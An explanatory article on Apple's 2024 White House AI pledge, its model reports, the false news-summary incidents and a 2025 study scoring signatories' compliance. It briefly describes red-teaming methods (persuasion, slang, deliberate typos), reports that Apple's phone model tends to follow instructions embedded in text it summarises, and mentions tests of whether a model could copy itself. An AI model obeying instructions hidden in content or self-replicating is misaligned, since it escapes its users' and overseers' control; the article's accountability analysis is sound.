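# Apple's 2024 White House pledge to report what its AI models can and cannot do

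## What Apple promised in July 2024

The White House voluntary commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI) that technology companies made to President Joe Biden's administration, beginning in July 2023. On 26 July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign. In the sixth promise, the public-reporting commitment, companies agree to publish a report on each significant new model they release. The report covers what the model can do, where it falls short, what people should and should not use it for, how the company tested the model's safety, and what risks it poses to society.

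Anyone can compare what Apple has published since July 2024 with what it promised, but the comparison is hard because the pledge exists in two versions and leaves important terms undefined. Read literally, neither version clearly covers the model that runs on an iPhone.

### The commitments and who signed them

The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its signatories agree to:

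1. test models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give people a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as a watermark;
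6. report publicly on their models;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, when the White House issued a revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, as FedScoop reported in *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*.

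In June 2024, the month before it signed the pledge, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of features for its phones, tablets and computers that use large generative models to rewrite text, summarise notifications, create pictures and carry out actions inside apps. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI commitments*, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, called the signing "a natural outgrowth" of that launch.

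Apple (2024) explained in a June article that much of Apple Intelligence runs on two language models. One has about 3 billion parameters (weights) and runs on the device. The other is larger and runs on Apple's servers. Both are foundation models, which a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Apple adapts them with small add-on modules called adapters. The phone loads one adapter to summarise an email, for example, and swaps in another for a different task, while the underlying model stays the same.

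### What a report has to contain

The public-reporting commitment has the same wording in both versions. Companies promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". They therefore do not have to report on unreleased models or minor updates, though the White House never defined "significant". A new Apple feature that only adds an adapter to an existing model is arguably not a new model. The reports must be public, so a private briefing for officials would not fulfill the promise.

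The commitment does not specify a format. A company could use a long technical report or a model card, which is a short public document stating what a model is for, how it performs and where people should not use it.

As for the contents, the headline of the commitment names capabilities, limitations, and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The paragraph under it adds four things that the reports "should include":

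- **Safety evaluations.** Companies report the evaluations they conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A company may therefore withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. The word "conducted" has a less obvious effect: a company that never ran a given test has nothing to report under this heading, though it may have broken the first commitment, on red-teaming.
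- **Significant limitations.** These are the weaknesses that affect what the model is fit for. Trivial faults can stay out.
- **Societal risks.** The text gives fairness and bias as examples and requires only a "discussion", so a company could comply without publishing a measurement.
- **Adversarial testing.** Here companies owe the *results* of the tests they used to judge whether the model was fit to release. The first commitment separately obliges them to disclose their red-teaming and safety *procedures* in the same reports. A company that describes its method at length and leaves out the findings has done half the job.

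The table shows how this might look in practice. Every sentence in it is invented, for an imaginary phone model.

| What to report | A sentence that would satisfy it | A sentence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | "The model summarises English texts of up to 3,000 words and translates between four languages." | "This is our smartest model yet." |
| Significant limitations | "When it summarises several conversations at once, one summary in twelve credits a remark to the wrong person." | "Like all AI, the model can make mistakes." |
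| Appropriate uses | "We built it to shorten and rewrite the user's own messages and notes." | "It helps with everyday life." |
| Inappropriate uses | "Do not use it to work out a dose of medicine." | "Please use AI responsibly." |
| Safety evaluations | "Chemists put 200 questions about nerve agents to the model, and it gave no usable help." | "We designed the model with safety in mind." |
| Societal risks | "Its summaries of job references drop praise for leadership more often when the candidate is a woman." | "We care about fairness." |
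| Results of adversarial testing | "Red-teamers got past the filters in 6% of attempts, mostly with misspelt words, and we retrained the model before release." | "We red-team every model before launch." |

Each sentence in the middle column tells readers something they can act on or check. The right-hand column could describe almost any model from any company. Someone could still argue that parts of it meet the pledge, because the White House set no standard of detail. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the commitments as a whole for giving no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. The researchers had to turn the text into 30 yes-or-no questions to score the signatories, and Apple came last. Seven of the questions cover public reporting and correspond to the rows above.

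### Which models count

Whether Apple owed such a report at all depends on the scope clause, and this is where the two versions differ.

Under the July 2023 text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Apple's 3-billion-parameter phone model is far less powerful than these, and its server model probably falls short too. Apple tested its models against GPT-4 in June 2024, but when it listed the rivals to which the server model "compares favorably", it named GPT-3.5 and three open models and left out GPT-4. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), the technical report Apple published in July, does place the server model ahead of GPT-4 on a test of using software tools, but one such result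 does not make a model more powerful overall. If Apple signed the July text, then, it very likely had no model in scope that summer, and would have one only if it built a model more powerful overall than the industry frontier.

In September the White House lowered the threshold for the commitments, which now applied to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" that signs. An Apple model is therefore covered if it is more powerful than Apple's own most advanced model, though it is unclear what "current" means.

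If the benchmark was set on the day of signing, 26 July 2024, it was Apple's server model, because Apple had already announced both that model and its phone model. The duty to report would then begin with the first later model that surpassed the server model. A future phone model would count only if it also surpassed the 2024 server model.

If "current" instead means the moment before each release, the first server model probably counts, because it was the strongest model Apple had offered. This is not certain, because the September text refers to models a company has "produced", whether or not it released them, and Apple says in its technical report that it also trains "larger models" on the same infrastructure. If one of those was finished and stronger, the server model would be out of scope too.

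The phone model is hard to bring under the pledge on either reading, because Apple introduced it alongside a stronger server model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Apple reported a score of 61.4 for the phone model and 75.4 for the server model. As long as Apple keeps its best model on its servers, a strict reader can argue that the pledge never requires a report on the phone model.

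That result fits poorly with the purpose of the commitment. In its first sentence, signatories acknowledge that people should know what the AI they use can and cannot do. Its headline also refers to a "model or system", and Apple presents the two models as parts of one system. The more sensible reading is that a report on a release like Apple Intelligence should cover both models. Otherwise, Apple's signature would have meant little in 2024, because Apple would have had no model to report on. Still, this argument relies on the commitment's purpose, and Apple could respond by pointing to the clause's literal wording.

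The record also doesn't settle which version Apple signed. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), Apple "signed onto the voluntary commitments" that 15 companies had made the year before. Those 15 include both the July and the September signatories, who had signed different scope clauses. A saved copy of the announcement shows link addresses, but none of the visible ones leads to either text. Press reports disagree on the date. Ayyub and Shakil's Reuters report, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, traced the commitments to July 2023, while Crouse's *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (2024) dated them to September.

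Apple more likely agreed to the September text, though this is a guess. That text was the newer of the two, and the White House had adopted it when it extended the scheme beyond the first seven companies.

### How long the promise lasts, and who checks

In both versions, companies state that they intend to keep the commitments until governments bring in regulations on "substantially the same issues". The clause gives no end date. It also does not specify which country's regulations would count, so a signatory that wanted to leave the pledge might argue that a foreign law had replaced it.

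President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues note, that did not undo what the companies had promised. Biden had issued the order in 2023, after the first 15 companies signed the commitments. The order built on the commitments, which never depended on it.

The pledge was voluntary, with no one to enforce it and no penalty for breaking it. On the day of the first signing, Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues later found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. The Biden administration described the commitments in 2023 as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Buchanan, discussing Apple's signature a year later,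 said that Congress would need to act.

A company can honour most of the commitments in private, so an outsider who finds no evidence cannot tell whether it did nothing or acted without disclosing it. Public reporting is a partial exception. Wang and colleagues point out that the sixth commitment is the only one in which companies promised to make information public. If a report is due and none appears, the public can see that the company has broken the commitment.

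Apple appears to have said nothing publicly about signing. The White House announcement and the Reuters and Tech Brew stories do not quote the company, and searches for an Apple statement found none, though one may exist. Apple's technical report, published on 29 July 2024, three days after the White House announced the signing, does not mention the pledge. OpenAI published the text of the commitments on its own website, in *Moving AI governance forward*. If Apple had done the same, it would be clear which scope clause it accepted.

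## The first report and the first product failures, July 2024 to January 2025

Apple published the technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (the "2024 report") on 29 July 2024. It is 47 pages long and names well over a hundred contributors. The report describes in detail what the models can do. It covers Apple's safety testing at length but gives few results, and it contains very little about the models' weaknesses, the uses people should avoid, or bias.

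### Did the pledge produce the report?

The pledge almost certainly did not prompt Apple's 2024 report, which has 47 pages of experiments and came out three days after the signing. Its reference list shows that Apple's staff consulted web pages on 4 May, 9 July and 11 July. Apple's web article of 10 June, "Introducing Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models", had already covered human comparisons with rival models, a test with hostile prompts and the grading of summaries. The report repeats the article's four "Responsible AI" principles word for word. Apple ended the article by promising more information "soon".

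Apple replaced the article's figures with those from the new report on 29 July, so the article no longer shows exactly what Apple claimed in June. Apple also seems to have edited the text. On 11 June the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted Apple's claim that the phone model outperforms Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The same sentence now also lists Llama-3-8B.

Apple may have talked to the White House for weeks before signing, and those talks could have influenced the safety chapter or the publication date. No public evidence confirms or rules this out. The report can still count towards the pledge, because companies promised only to publish, whatever their motives. But it is poor evidence that signing changed anything at Apple.

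### Capabilities

The phone model has about 2.7 billion parameters. Apple made it by cutting down a 6.4-billion-parameter model and training the result partly to copy a larger model's predictions. Apple trained the server model from scratch on 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It gives the number of chips used to train the server model, but not its size.

Besides the MMLU scores, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports many results for the server model before fine-tuning. It scored 72.4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 64.4 on MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. Such scores depend heavily on how the test is set up. For example, the server model's MMLU score drops from 75.4 to 67.2 in another standard test suite, and Apple warns that many of that suite's settings are unusual.

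Apple puts more weight on human judgement. It collected 1,393 prompts, showed graders two anonymous answers to each, and asked which was better. Against Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the phone model won 47.7% of the comparisons, tied 24.2% and lost 28.1%. The server model won 51.5% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tied 27.4% and lost 21.1%. Apple overstates the results when it concludes that graders preferred its models "over competitor models". In its own chart, one of the phone model's five rivals and two of the server model's five beat Apple's model more often than they lost to it.

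The phone model in these comparisons also differs from the one on people's phones. Apple tested it without adapters and at 16 bits per weight, whereas the version on phones averages 3.7 bits. In an appendix, Apple shows that compression lowers scores even after a repair step. The compressed model kept 94.8% of its score on an instruction-following test and 96.0% on GSM8K.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an outside test of the server model, found that it scored noticeably below Apple's published figures when given five worked examples before each question. When given no examples and told to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. The paper suggests that differences in configuration probably explain most of the gap, so this is weak evidence against Apple's numbers.

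### Safety tests

Apple sorts sensitive content into 12 main categories and 51 subcategories. It names five of these, including "Illegal Activities" and "Graphic Violence", but does not publish the full list. Each feature has its own policy based on these categories, so a tool that rewrites the user's own text may handle content that Apple would block elsewhere. Separate guardrail models check each feature's inputs and outputs.

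Apple used its own staff, outside workers and automated methods for red-teaming. A human red-teamer receives a category from the taxonomy and a method of attack, such as persuasion, slang or deliberate typos, and writes a prompt meant to draw out content in that category. If the prompt fails, the red-teamer can keep trying for a fixed number of turns. The red-teamer then rates how harmful the output was. Apple red-teams individual features as well as the underlying models.

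Apple explains the red-teaming procedure clearly but does not report what the red-teamers found. It gives no number of attempts, success rate or example of a weakness they discovered. It also reports no test of whether the models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system.

Apple does publish results for a related test. It assembled more than a thousand adversarial prompts on harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy, ran them through its own models and ten others, and had human graders judge whether each answer broke its safety policy. The violation rate is the share of answers that did.

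| Apple model | Its violation rate | Range for the five rivals | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 7.5% | 13.6% to 51.3% | Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B |
| Server model | 6.3% | 22.6% to 47.5% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, DBRX-Instruct, Mixtral-8x22B |

Chance does not explain the gap between Apple and its rivals. With a thousand prompts, the margin of error around 7.5% is about 1.6 percentage points. (The same arithmetic means that Apple's two models are roughly level.)

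The comparison favours Apple because Apple wrote the policy that defines a violation and trained its models to follow it. More than a tenth of the data in the later stage of training was adversarial or concerned safety or sensitive topics. Other companies trained their models to follow other rules, so GPT-4 could answer as OpenAI intended and still violate Apple's policy.

Apple also dropped "easy" prompts, which successive versions of its model had reliably answered harmlessly, so the remaining prompts were harder for its models than a random set of hostile prompts. For both reasons, the 7.5% figure does not indicate how often an iPhone produces something harmful in ordinary use.

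The rate also combines very different failures, counting an invented fact and a racial slur as one violation each. Without a breakdown, nobody outside Apple can tell which was more common. A low rate does not show that a model is useful either, since a model that refused every request would score close to zero. Apple partly addressed this with a second test, in which graders compared pairs of answers to the safety prompts for both safety and helpfulness. The phone model won between 43% and 71% of these comparisons, depending on the rival, and the server model won between 59% and 67%.

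In the web article, Apple acknowledges "the limitation of our safety benchmark", given how much large language models can do, but the 2024 report has no such sentence.

### Limitations, uses and bias

The 2024 report has no section on any of these. The table shows the closest passages.

| Under the pledge | Closest passage in the 2024 report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Significant limitations | The phone model is "prone to following instructions or answering questions" that appear in a text it should summarise | How often it still does so after Apple's extra training |
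| Appropriate uses | Apple made the models for "helping users do everyday activities across their Apple products" | Where those activities end |
| Inappropriate uses | Apple tries to identify how its tools "may be misused or lead to potential harm" | Any use that Apple advises against |
| Bias | Apple works "to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases" | Any measurement or finding |

The table is slightly unfair to Apple on limitations, because the fourth appendix of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes one that is specific and checkable. Apple tested how well the server model handles long texts, and the model's average score fell from 91.7 at about 4,000 tokens to 75.8 at about 24,600 and 43.3 at about 32,800. Apple concludes that the model can effectively use at most 24,000 tokens for anything beyond simple retrieval. But this result concerns the server model,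 and few iPhone owners will read an appendix to a technical paper.

Apple covers appropriate uses better than the quotation suggests, since it also names features such as rewriting text and summarising notifications. It names no uses to avoid, although a MedQA score of 64.4 for the stronger of the two models would have justified a warning. Apple could argue that it didn't need one because it offers "well-defined tools" and so decides what the models do. This is partly reasonable, but someone can still have the phone summarise an email from a doctor.

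On bias, Apple writes that it consulted academics and ethicists about "the potential disparate impact these risks may have on certain groups". It doesn't report what they told it, or whether it tested for such an impact. The non-profit AI Forensics later ran such a test, described in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by having Apple's phone model summarise 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, AI Forensics reached the model through the framework that Apple offers to app developers. The group probably tested a later version, so the percentages may not hold for the 2024 model, but they show the kind of result that Apple could have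 published.

### The notification summaries

Within six months of the 2024 report, one feature it described had failed in public. It uses the AI model on Apple's phones to shorten notifications so that people can scan them on the lock screen, and the report includes a case study of how Apple built and evaluated the feature.

Apple trained the adapter for summaries on examples written by its server model, after filtering out the bad ones, including some that the source text did not support. Full-time Apple employees with degrees in writing-related subjects then rated each of the adapter's summaries "good", "neutral" or "poor" on composition, comprehensiveness, groundedness, following instructions and harmfulness. Groundedness covers details that are "exaggerated, inferred, inaccurate, or hallucinated". A summary rated "poor" on any of these counted as poor overall.

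Apple's main finding is that its model "overall outperforms" three open models, but at least 10% of the notification summaries from each of the four models were poor. Apple does not say how many of these were false and how many were only clumsy or badly formatted. It also does not say whether the test included news alerts, although it did include "stacked" inputs, where one summary covers several items.

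The trouble began with stacked news alerts. On 21 November 2024, a summary of three New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC described the case but could not verify the screenshot of the summary.

Apple began releasing the features in Britain on 11 December, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. That week, a summary under the BBC's name read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two items in the summary were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

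More errors followed on 3 January 2025, when summaries of BBC alerts said prematurely that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship and falsely that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The date comes from Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025).

Apple responded on 6 January in a statement reported in the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. It said the features were "in beta" and promised an update to make clearer which text was an AI summary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label would leave readers to work out whether the news was true.

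On 15 January, an Apple summary of Washington Post alerts got everything wrong, according to Reilly in CNN's *Apple is pulling its AI-generated notifications for news after generating fake headlines*. The summary included the false claim that Pete Hegseth had been fired. The next day, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its iPhone software. Associated Press' *Apple pulls error-prone AI-generated news summaries in its beta iPhone software* (2025) and Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025) confirm the timing. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple as saying, "We are working on improvements". Summaries for other apps continued but now appeared in italics.

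Apple came closest to warning of these errors in the web article, where it notes that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details". This arguably covers the Netanyahu error, in which a warrant became an arrest, but it doesn't cover the Mangione error, in which the model added an event that never happened. The article's other finding on risk is that the adapter did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of targeted adversarial examples, which is a different problem. Apple left even the remark about nuance out of the longer, more technical 2024 report.

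Apple had considered the problem of invented details, because its graders were marking summaries down for them. The pledge covers significant limitations, and a feature that can put false news under a broadcaster's name has one, even if Apple could argue that everybody knows language models make things up and that a bad headline in a beta feature hardly needs a technical report. Apple could have used the grades to report how often its summaries contained unsupported claims, but it published only the combined figure.

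When Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment, it added a plain warning to the new test software. A screenshot in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* shows that people who turned on the summaries were told the feature "will occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the meaning" of a notification. When Apple restored news summaries in a test version in July 2025, it added a second warning in red, which AppleInsider reproduced: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines."

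## How researchers scored Apple in 2025

In a paper posted on 11 August 2025, Jennifer Wang (Brown University), Kayla Huang (Harvard), and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (Stanford) scored all 16 signatories against the White House commitments. Apple came last, with 4 points out of 30 (13%). It scored 1 out of 7 for public reporting (14%).

Apple would still rank last overall if it were given every debatable point. Its last place on public reporting is less certain, because at least two of its six failing scores there look too harsh by the researchers' own standards.

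### How the scoring worked

The researchers based each of their 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, on an excerpt from the White House text. The public reporting commitment has seven indicators, more than any other. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt asks, and 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

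The researchers counted nothing published after 31 December 2024, and they ignored press coverage, leaks and outside tests. Apple's score therefore did not reflect the false news summaries on iPhones or the technical report Apple published in July 2025.

The researchers first collected model cards, technical reports and company policies by hand. They then ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done under each indicator since the start of 2023, and read the pages it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship: o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, Nova for Amazon and the Apple Foundation Models for Apple. They chose flagships partly because the September 2023 version of the commitments refers to each company's "most advanced model". This choice put Apple's models in the study but did not settle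 whether the pledge covers them.

Two of the four researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four then discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this rate "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. About half of the final marks were passes, and two people assigning passes at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement.

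The researchers worked out their detailed criteria during scoring, as disagreements came up. They attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. That seems fair, but it also means any single score is worth checking.

### Apple's marks on public reporting

The average score for public reporting was 64%. Anthropic scored 100%, and the four companies just above Apple (Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI) each scored 43%. The table gives Apple's mark on each indicator and the reason for it. The last column shows how many companies passed each indicator, counted from the marks that Wang and colleagues published.

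| What the company had to report | Apple's mark | Reason given | Companies that passed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Pass | The technical report covers the models' language and reasoning abilities | 16 |
| Limitations | Fail | The only limitation discussed is a general one, about using language models as graders | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | Fail | "No relevant evidence found" | 12 |
| Inappropriate uses | Fail | "No relevant evidence found" | 15 |
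| Safety evaluations | Fail | "Apple reports safety evaluations", including responses to adversarial prompts and human ratings of harmfulness | 5 |
| Societal risks | Fail | "No relevant evidence found" | 7 |
| Results of adversarial testing | Fail | Apple describes its red-teaming methods but not the results | 5 |

Many other signatories shared some of Apple's failures. Eleven of the 16 failed on safety evaluations, eleven on adversarial testing and nine on societal risks. Apple was unusual in also failing on limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses, which are the easiest items to fix. Testing a model for bias takes people and time, but a company can write down in an afternoon what its model is for and what it does badly.

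Amazon earned six of the seven points with just two documents. Three came from the "service card", Amazon's version of a model card, for its Nova models. The card lists intended uses and limitations, and it warns that Amazon did not design the models to give legal, medical or financial opinions or advice. The other three came from the Nova technical report: one for capabilities, one for safety evaluations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and one for tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, which the researchers counted as societal risks. Like Apple, Amazon missed the seventh point because it described its red-teaming without giving the results.

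Anthropic earned that point by publishing findings from its red-teaming of Claude 3.5. It also reported testing for discrimination and stereotyping, and for whether the model could copy itself or help with cyberattacks. For limitations, the researchers accepted a passage on "areas for improvement" in the model card for Claude 3, the previous generation.

Apple was the only company to fail on inappropriate uses, although the standard was very easy to meet. OpenAI passed with its usage policies, Inflection with its terms of service and Adobe with its user guidelines. Such rules can be written without knowing how the model performs, but they do tell customers which uses the company doesn't want.

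OpenAI came first of the 16, with 25 points out of 30, yet it failed on both limitations and appropriate uses. The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI's document on o1 described several safety challenges, but they wanted a "comprehensive description" of the model's limitations. They also found that OpenAI's policies listed only prohibited uses.

### The entry on safety evaluations

Apple's entry on safety evaluations looks like a mistake. Apple received a fail, but the reason given is that it reports these evaluations, which seems like grounds for a pass.

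The scoring criteria at the end of the paper probably explain Apple's score. To earn this point, a company's evaluations had to "target severe safety risks such as CBRN and child safety", and not only toxicity and bias. Wang and colleagues explicitly applied this rule to four other companies. They failed Cohere because its tests covered toxicity and bias but no severe risks. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results but failed because none concerned CBRN. Apple's 2024 report contains no test of whether its models could help someone build a weapon, so Apple would fail under the same rule. The researchers probably applied it to Apple but left the second half of the explanation out of the entry.

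A clerical error is still possible, because the paper contains others. For example, its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, but its table of marks gives Palantir full points. Apple's mark fits the written criterion, so any error is more likely to be in the explanation than in the mark.

On the wording alone, Apple has a reasonable claim to the point, because the public-reporting commitment covers only evaluations that a company has "conducted". Apple had also already lost a point under the red-teaming commitment for not covering the listed risks, so a company that never tests for weapons risks loses two points for one omission. The researchers could reply that a safety report is inadequate if it leaves out the gravest dangers, which the White House had singled out.

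With this point, Apple would score 2 out of 7 on public reporting (29%) and 5 out of 30 overall (17%), still last on both. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia would have the same claim to the point, and if all five companies received it, the average for public reporting would rise from 64% to 69%.

### Two marks that look too harsh

Apple has a stronger case on limitations. The criterion requires weaknesses specific to the company's own model, and the researchers found only a general remark about language models as graders. But the same technical report's appendix on how the server model handles long texts describes a weakness specific to Apple's model.

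Other companies passed with less. Cohere earned the point by listing the languages its model supports. Google earned it with what Wang and colleagues describe as a short section at the end of its Gemini report noting "that there are limitations." Compared with these, Apple's appendix deserved a pass. But passing doesn't show that Apple seriously kept this part of the pledge. The 2024 report leaves out how often the notification summaries contained false statements, and the indicator was too easy to pass for that omission to affect the score.

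The mark on appropriate uses has a similar problem. The criterion requires only that a company publicly report the "intended uses" of its models. Palantir passed because it describes many areas in which customers can use its platform, and Cohere passed by naming tasks such as generating text. Apple's report gives little detail about intended uses, but it does name everyday activities and features, which is hard to reconcile with "no relevant evidence found".

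The next table shows what happens to Apple's score if it gains these points. Every other company keeps its published marks.

| Points added | Public reporting | Overall | Apple's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 7 (14%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | Last on both |
| Safety evaluations | 2 of 7 (29%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | Last on both |
| Limitations and appropriate uses | 3 of 7 (43%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | Level with four companies on reporting, last overall |
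| All three | 4 of 7 (57%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | Ahead of four companies on reporting, last overall |

The decision not to give Apple the point for adversarial testing is more debatable. Apple published the share of hostile prompts that drew a bad answer from its models, which could count as results. But the researchers wanted the findings of the red-teaming itself, and they denied Amazon, Google and Meta the point for the same reason, so the scoring is at least consistent. If Apple received this point too, it would have 8 out of 30, still below the next-lowest companies, which have 11.

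Nothing in the 2024 report rescues Apple on inappropriate uses or societal risks.

### Objections to the score

Apple signed five months before the cutoff, while the other 15 companies had all signed at least 15 months before it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but do not adjust for it. They also found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Two months can hardly explain a gap that large, and the researchers suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

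Lack of time is a good excuse for some of Apple's zeros, since setting up a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, or a channel for sharing risks with rival companies, could well take more than five months. It is a poor excuse for the gaps in public reporting. Apple published its long technical report within days of signing, so it had the material and the staff. The missing items would have added a page or two, and Apple could have put them on its website at any time before the end of the year.

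Another criticism is that yes-or-no marks give no credit for partial disclosure. The researchers concede that such marks are "potentially reductive" but defend them as simpler to apply and less subjective. The marks hurt Apple more than most companies because its report often gives only part of the information. It describes a red-teaming method without the findings, and includes a safety benchmark without a breakdown. A reader who sees 14% might think Apple published almost nothing, but its report is long and very detailed on capabilities. Finer marks would help other companies too, though, since Amazon, Google and Meta would all gain something for describing their red-teaming.

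The overall score also has a quirk in its four indicators on marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight companies received all four points automatically because their flagship models produce neither. Apple makes image models and scored zero because it had said it would label AI images in their metadata but had not, in the researchers' view, shown that it did. Without these indicators, Apple would still have the lowest score, with 4 points out of 26 (15%), followed by Adobe and Inflection with 7 each (27%).

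Wang and colleagues themselves caution that a lack of public evidence does not show that a company failed to act. Apple could guard its model weights as closely as any company in the world and still score zero if it did not say how. This seriously weakens the overall mark of 13% as a measure of what Apple did, because 23 of the 30 indicators concern things it was free to do in private. Apple earned three points on those 23 indicators. One was for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, which all 16 companies had joined, and the other two were for research on AI safety and on privacy.

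The objection has little force for public reporting, because Apple promised to publish. If Apple knows how its summaries treat people of different ethnic groups but has told nobody, it has not reported it. The only part of the objection that still applies is that the researchers may have missed something Apple did publish. They admit that their sources are not exhaustive and blame companies for burying documents deep in their websites. The appendix on long texts suggests that they missed something at least once, in a document they cited.

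Apple itself could have lowered that risk by pointing to the evidence. Eight of the signatories, not including Apple, had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done.

The researchers do not describe any stage at which companies could see and dispute their scores. In an earlier review for MIT Technology Review, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories of July 2023 for their side, and six replied. She did not contact Apple, which signed in 2024.

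## What Apple has published since, July 2025 to December 2026

Apple published its second technical report on 17 July 2025, too late for the scoring study. It deserves a better mark than the first report, mainly because Apple now names a job its phone model isn't meant for, and its developer guidance adds several more. Apple published safety violation rates in 2024, but neither the 2025 report nor its June 2026 article on the next generation of models contains any. Apple promised a full report on that generation for the summer of 2026, but there was still no sign of it in early December.

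### The 2025 report

The new report is a second edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, subtitled "Tech Report 2025" (the "2025 report"). Like the first, it covers a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on phones and a larger one that runs on servers. Both can now interpret images as well as text, and Apple designed them to support 16 languages.

The server model is probably the first Apple model that the September 2023 scope clause covers under either reading of "current". It scored 80.2 on the MMLU exam, compared with 75.4 for the 2024 server model, though the test settings may have differed. The phone model scored 67.9, so a strict reading of the clause could still exclude it.

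Wang and colleagues did not mark the 2025 report. The marks below come from applying their criteria to Apple's text, and they might have decided some marks differently.

| What the company has to report | Mark | Closest evidence in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Pass | Benchmark scores, and human comparisons with rival models in several languages |
| Limitations | Pass | The phone model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" |
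| Appropriate uses | Pass | Summarising, extracting details, refining text, short dialogue, creative writing |
| Inappropriate uses | Pass, with help from Apple's developer documents | The same sentence about chatbots |
| Safety evaluations | Fail | Apple tested the models on "high-risk and sensitive content" but gives no results |
| Societal risks | Fail | Apple lists bias and stereotypes as a risk and describes its countermeasures, with no findings |
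| Results of adversarial testing | Fail | Apple red-teamed its features for risks specific to each region but does not report what it found |

That makes 4 out of 7 (57%), up from 1 out of 7 in the scoring study but below the study's average of 64%.

Apple is more candid about capabilities than it was in 2024. It acknowledges that its server model trails Meta's similarly sized Llama 4 Scout and is further behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also reports that compressing the phone model to 2 bits per weight lowered its MMLU score from 67.8 to 64.4. This time, some of the human comparisons also used the compressed model.

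Apple made at least two slips in reporting the numbers. It writes that its phone model beats Google's Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, but its own table shows Gemma ahead by 77.8 to 74.9. In a web article about the same models, Apple (2025) says compression *improves* the phone model's MMLU score by 1.5%. That sentence may be left over from an earlier version, since Apple updated the article's figures on the day it released the report.

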